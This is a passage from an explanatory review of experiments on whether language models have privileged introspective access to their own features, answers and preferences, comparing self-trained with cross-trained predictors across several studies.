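The target explained itself much better than Qwen explained it, but Llama 3 8B explained the target just as well, so the advantage isn't exclusive to the target. In a second experiment, Gemma 2 9B scored 43 on its own features, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.

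Much of the outsiders' difficulty seems to come from converting the target's patterns into a form they can use. The 70B model uses longer lists of numbers than the target, so the researchers had to add a layer that does this conversion. When the layer started from random values, the 70B model scored 12.6 on complete states. Training the layer beforehand to align the two models raised the score to 33.8, although it gave the explainer no self-knowledge.

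For the second kind of explanation, the models predicted the results of activation patching. For example, the researchers copied part of a model's computation on "Rome is the capital of" into its computation on "Paris is the capital of". The explainer then had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. For the third kind, the explainer had to predict how the target would answer an exam question without the hint. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

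| Target and task | Self-trained | Cross-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, patching | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, patching | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, hints | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hints | 63.8% | 56.7% |

On hints, the average advantage is 16 points. Llama was the weaker explainer overall but still beat Qwen at explaining Llama, so greater ability can't account for both results. The translation problem can't either, because the explainers read the questions and hints as ordinary text. On patching, Qwen got 59.9% right without access to the copied numbers, which suggests much of its success there also came from the text.

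Self-simulation could explain the hint results. To predict its own answer, Qwen only has to answer the question, even if it gets it wrong, while Llama has to predict Qwen's mistakes as well as its correct answers. If Llama gives its own answer instead, its prediction will be right only when the two models agree.

Some of the detailed scores support this explanation. When Llama was the target, the two explainers were almost equally good at saying whether the answer would change, with scores of 74.2 for Llama and 71.3 for Qwen. Llama had a larger lead in naming the answer without the hint, at 75.3% to 67.8%. When Qwen was the target, the self-trained model was much better at both. The two targets also received different hints. Qwen's hint named an option as the answer, while Llama's named an option as the answer to a previous, unrelated question. The size of the advantage may therefore depend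 on the hint as well as the model.

### No advantage on varied behaviour

*Would this change your answer?* applied the test to its much more varied claims about the effects of editing a prompt. It used the same two models as the hint experiment, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. It trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other model.

The self-trained model didn't beat the cross-trained one for either target. The test used 1,497 claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama, all from investigations kept out of training. If both predictors are right about 75% of the time, random variation in samples of this size could hide a difference of up to about 3 percentage points. A difference as large as the 25-point one for Qwen with hints would have been obvious.

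The null result means that an outsider could learn equally well, from the same claims, whatever the models learned from this training. The models may still have privileged information that the training failed to bring out or that didn't help with these questions. The study gives two possible reasons for the conflict with Li and colleagues: privileged access may be fragile, or it may take more training data to appear when the tasks are varied.

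### Borrowing another model's explanation

In a 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access without training any models. Observers predicted a model's answers better after reading its explanations. To test whether the source of the explanations mattered, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used only observers from outside both families and tested the three strongest models of each family.

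The table shows the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage was small but statistically significant in all five families. Borrowed explanations gave observers 88% to 95% of the benefit of the models' own. Without explanations, observers were wrong about 28% of the time, so an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points on this measure equals only about 0.5 to 1.2 points of accuracy. The test of varied claims could easily have missed an effect of that size.

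Some of the advantage may come from reasoning that a model writes before it answers and can consult when it explains itself. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, had the smallest advantage. Mayne and colleagues take that advantage as evidence of introspection because these models had no written reasoning to consult.

This design rules out the possibility that any sensible explanation of the same answer would help equally. But the other model was explaining its own answer and, unlike the outsider in the standard test, had never seen the target's answers to other questions. Two models can agree that a patient has heart disease while one gives more weight to age and the other to chest pain. Each could state its general view of heart disease without examining how it reached this answer, and that view would still predict its answers better than the other model's view would. The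 comparison therefore doesn't support the study's conclusion that the explanations contain information nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs, because no outsider had the chance to learn from those inputs and outputs.

### Preferences installed by training

A different approach is to give a model preferences that the researchers know, then ask it to describe them. Plunkett and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each choosing between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher score:

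score = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *o*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of attribute *i*, and *o*ᵢ is the option's value for it on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −80 for ceiling height and 40 for natural light, and two condos are equal on the other attributes. A condo with values of 1 and 0.5 scores −80 + 20 = −60, while one with 0.2 and 0.3 scores −16 + 12 = −4, so Macbeth chooses the second condo. Each model trained on 50 choices by each decision-maker but was never given the weights.

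After this training, the researchers estimated the weights from each model's new choices, then asked the model in separate sessions how heavily it weighed each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

| Preferences | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Installed, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Installed, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
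| The model's own, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The researchers trained each model to report the weights by showing it the correct ones for half of the decision-makers, then tested it on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped. The last two rows cover 100 new decision-makers, for whom the researchers had installed no preferences.

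General knowledge can't explain the reports of installed preferences, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The original models, which hadn't been trained on the choices, gave reports that barely correlated with the installed weights (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, since no session contained both choices and reports.

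But this isn't evidence of privileged access as Binder and colleagues define it, because they exclude anything someone could work out from the training data. A statistician with the 5,000 training choices could estimate Macbeth's weights without using the model. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for introspection, and that learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to describe them.

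The improvement on the models' own preferences is harder to explain this way. The training reports contained random weights for other decision-makers, so the models couldn't have learned from them what they would prefer in a new case. They may have learned to consult their preferences, or just to use the scale properly. The study didn't include an outside model trained on the same reports, which would have been a useful comparison.

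### Why the results conflict

Both experiments used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the similarity of the two models can't explain why self-training helped with hints but not with varied claims. Their similarity could still affect the size of an advantage, as it did with features. A cross-trained model from another family is therefore a weak test of whether the advantage belongs to the model itself, and a close relative of the target, such as Llama 3 8B, would be a stronger one.

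The amount of training data isn't a convincing explanation either. The 23,944 claims are not far short of the 30,000 examples Binder and colleagues used when they found a large advantage. However, the claims cover far more kinds of behaviour, so each kind has fewer examples. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that a model must learn the target's general habits before privileged information can help.

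The feature experiment points in the opposite direction. With only 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing its own features, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score for describing the same features. On the table's scale, those scores are roughly 54 and 25. The 29-point gap shrank to 6 with all the data, so self-knowledge helped most when data was scarce. But Qwen also had to learn to read Llama's internal numbers, so the same may not hold for claims written in ordinary language.

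Variety alone can't explain the conflict, since Binder and colleagues found no advantage on "Are you sure?", a task as narrow as the hints. Adapter size doesn't explain it either. The tests with varied claims used rank-64 adapters, but Llama 70B showed its large advantage on hypothetical questions with rank-32 adapters.

Another difference is whether the predictor can see the target's original answer.

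| Test | What the model predicts | Can it see the target's original answer? | Advantage over the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, hypothetical questions | A property of a short answer | No | 13 to 17 points |
| Li and colleagues, hints | The answer without the hint | No | 7 to 25 points |
| Binder and colleagues, "Are you sure?" | Whether the answer will change | Yes | −2 points |
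| *Would this change your answer?* | Whether an edit would change the behaviour | Yes | None found |

When the answer is hidden, the target can work it out by simulating itself, while the outsider has to guess. A transcript gives the outsider the answer. This explanation fits all four results, and it would mean that the large advantages mostly reflect a model's ability to compute its own short answers. It is also compatible with the patching results of Guo and colleagues, in which answers and explanations depended on much of the same internal information.

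The explanation is incomplete, because the transcript doesn't show what the target would do after the change. In principle, Llama could have beaten GPT-4o by simulating its own response to "Are you sure?" Simulation would be harder with varied claims, since the responses are often long and the claim may concern a detail near the end. Response length could explain the null result with varied claims even if seeing the transcript made no difference.

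To separate these possibilities, researchers could repeat the hint experiment with the same two models and training data, once with the target's answer visible and once with it hidden. If the advantage disappeared when both models could see the answer, it would have come from computing that answer. If the advantage remained, and a close relative of the target couldn't match it, that would be much stronger evidence that a model knows something about its own decisions that others can't learn from its behaviour. No one appears to have published this experiment.
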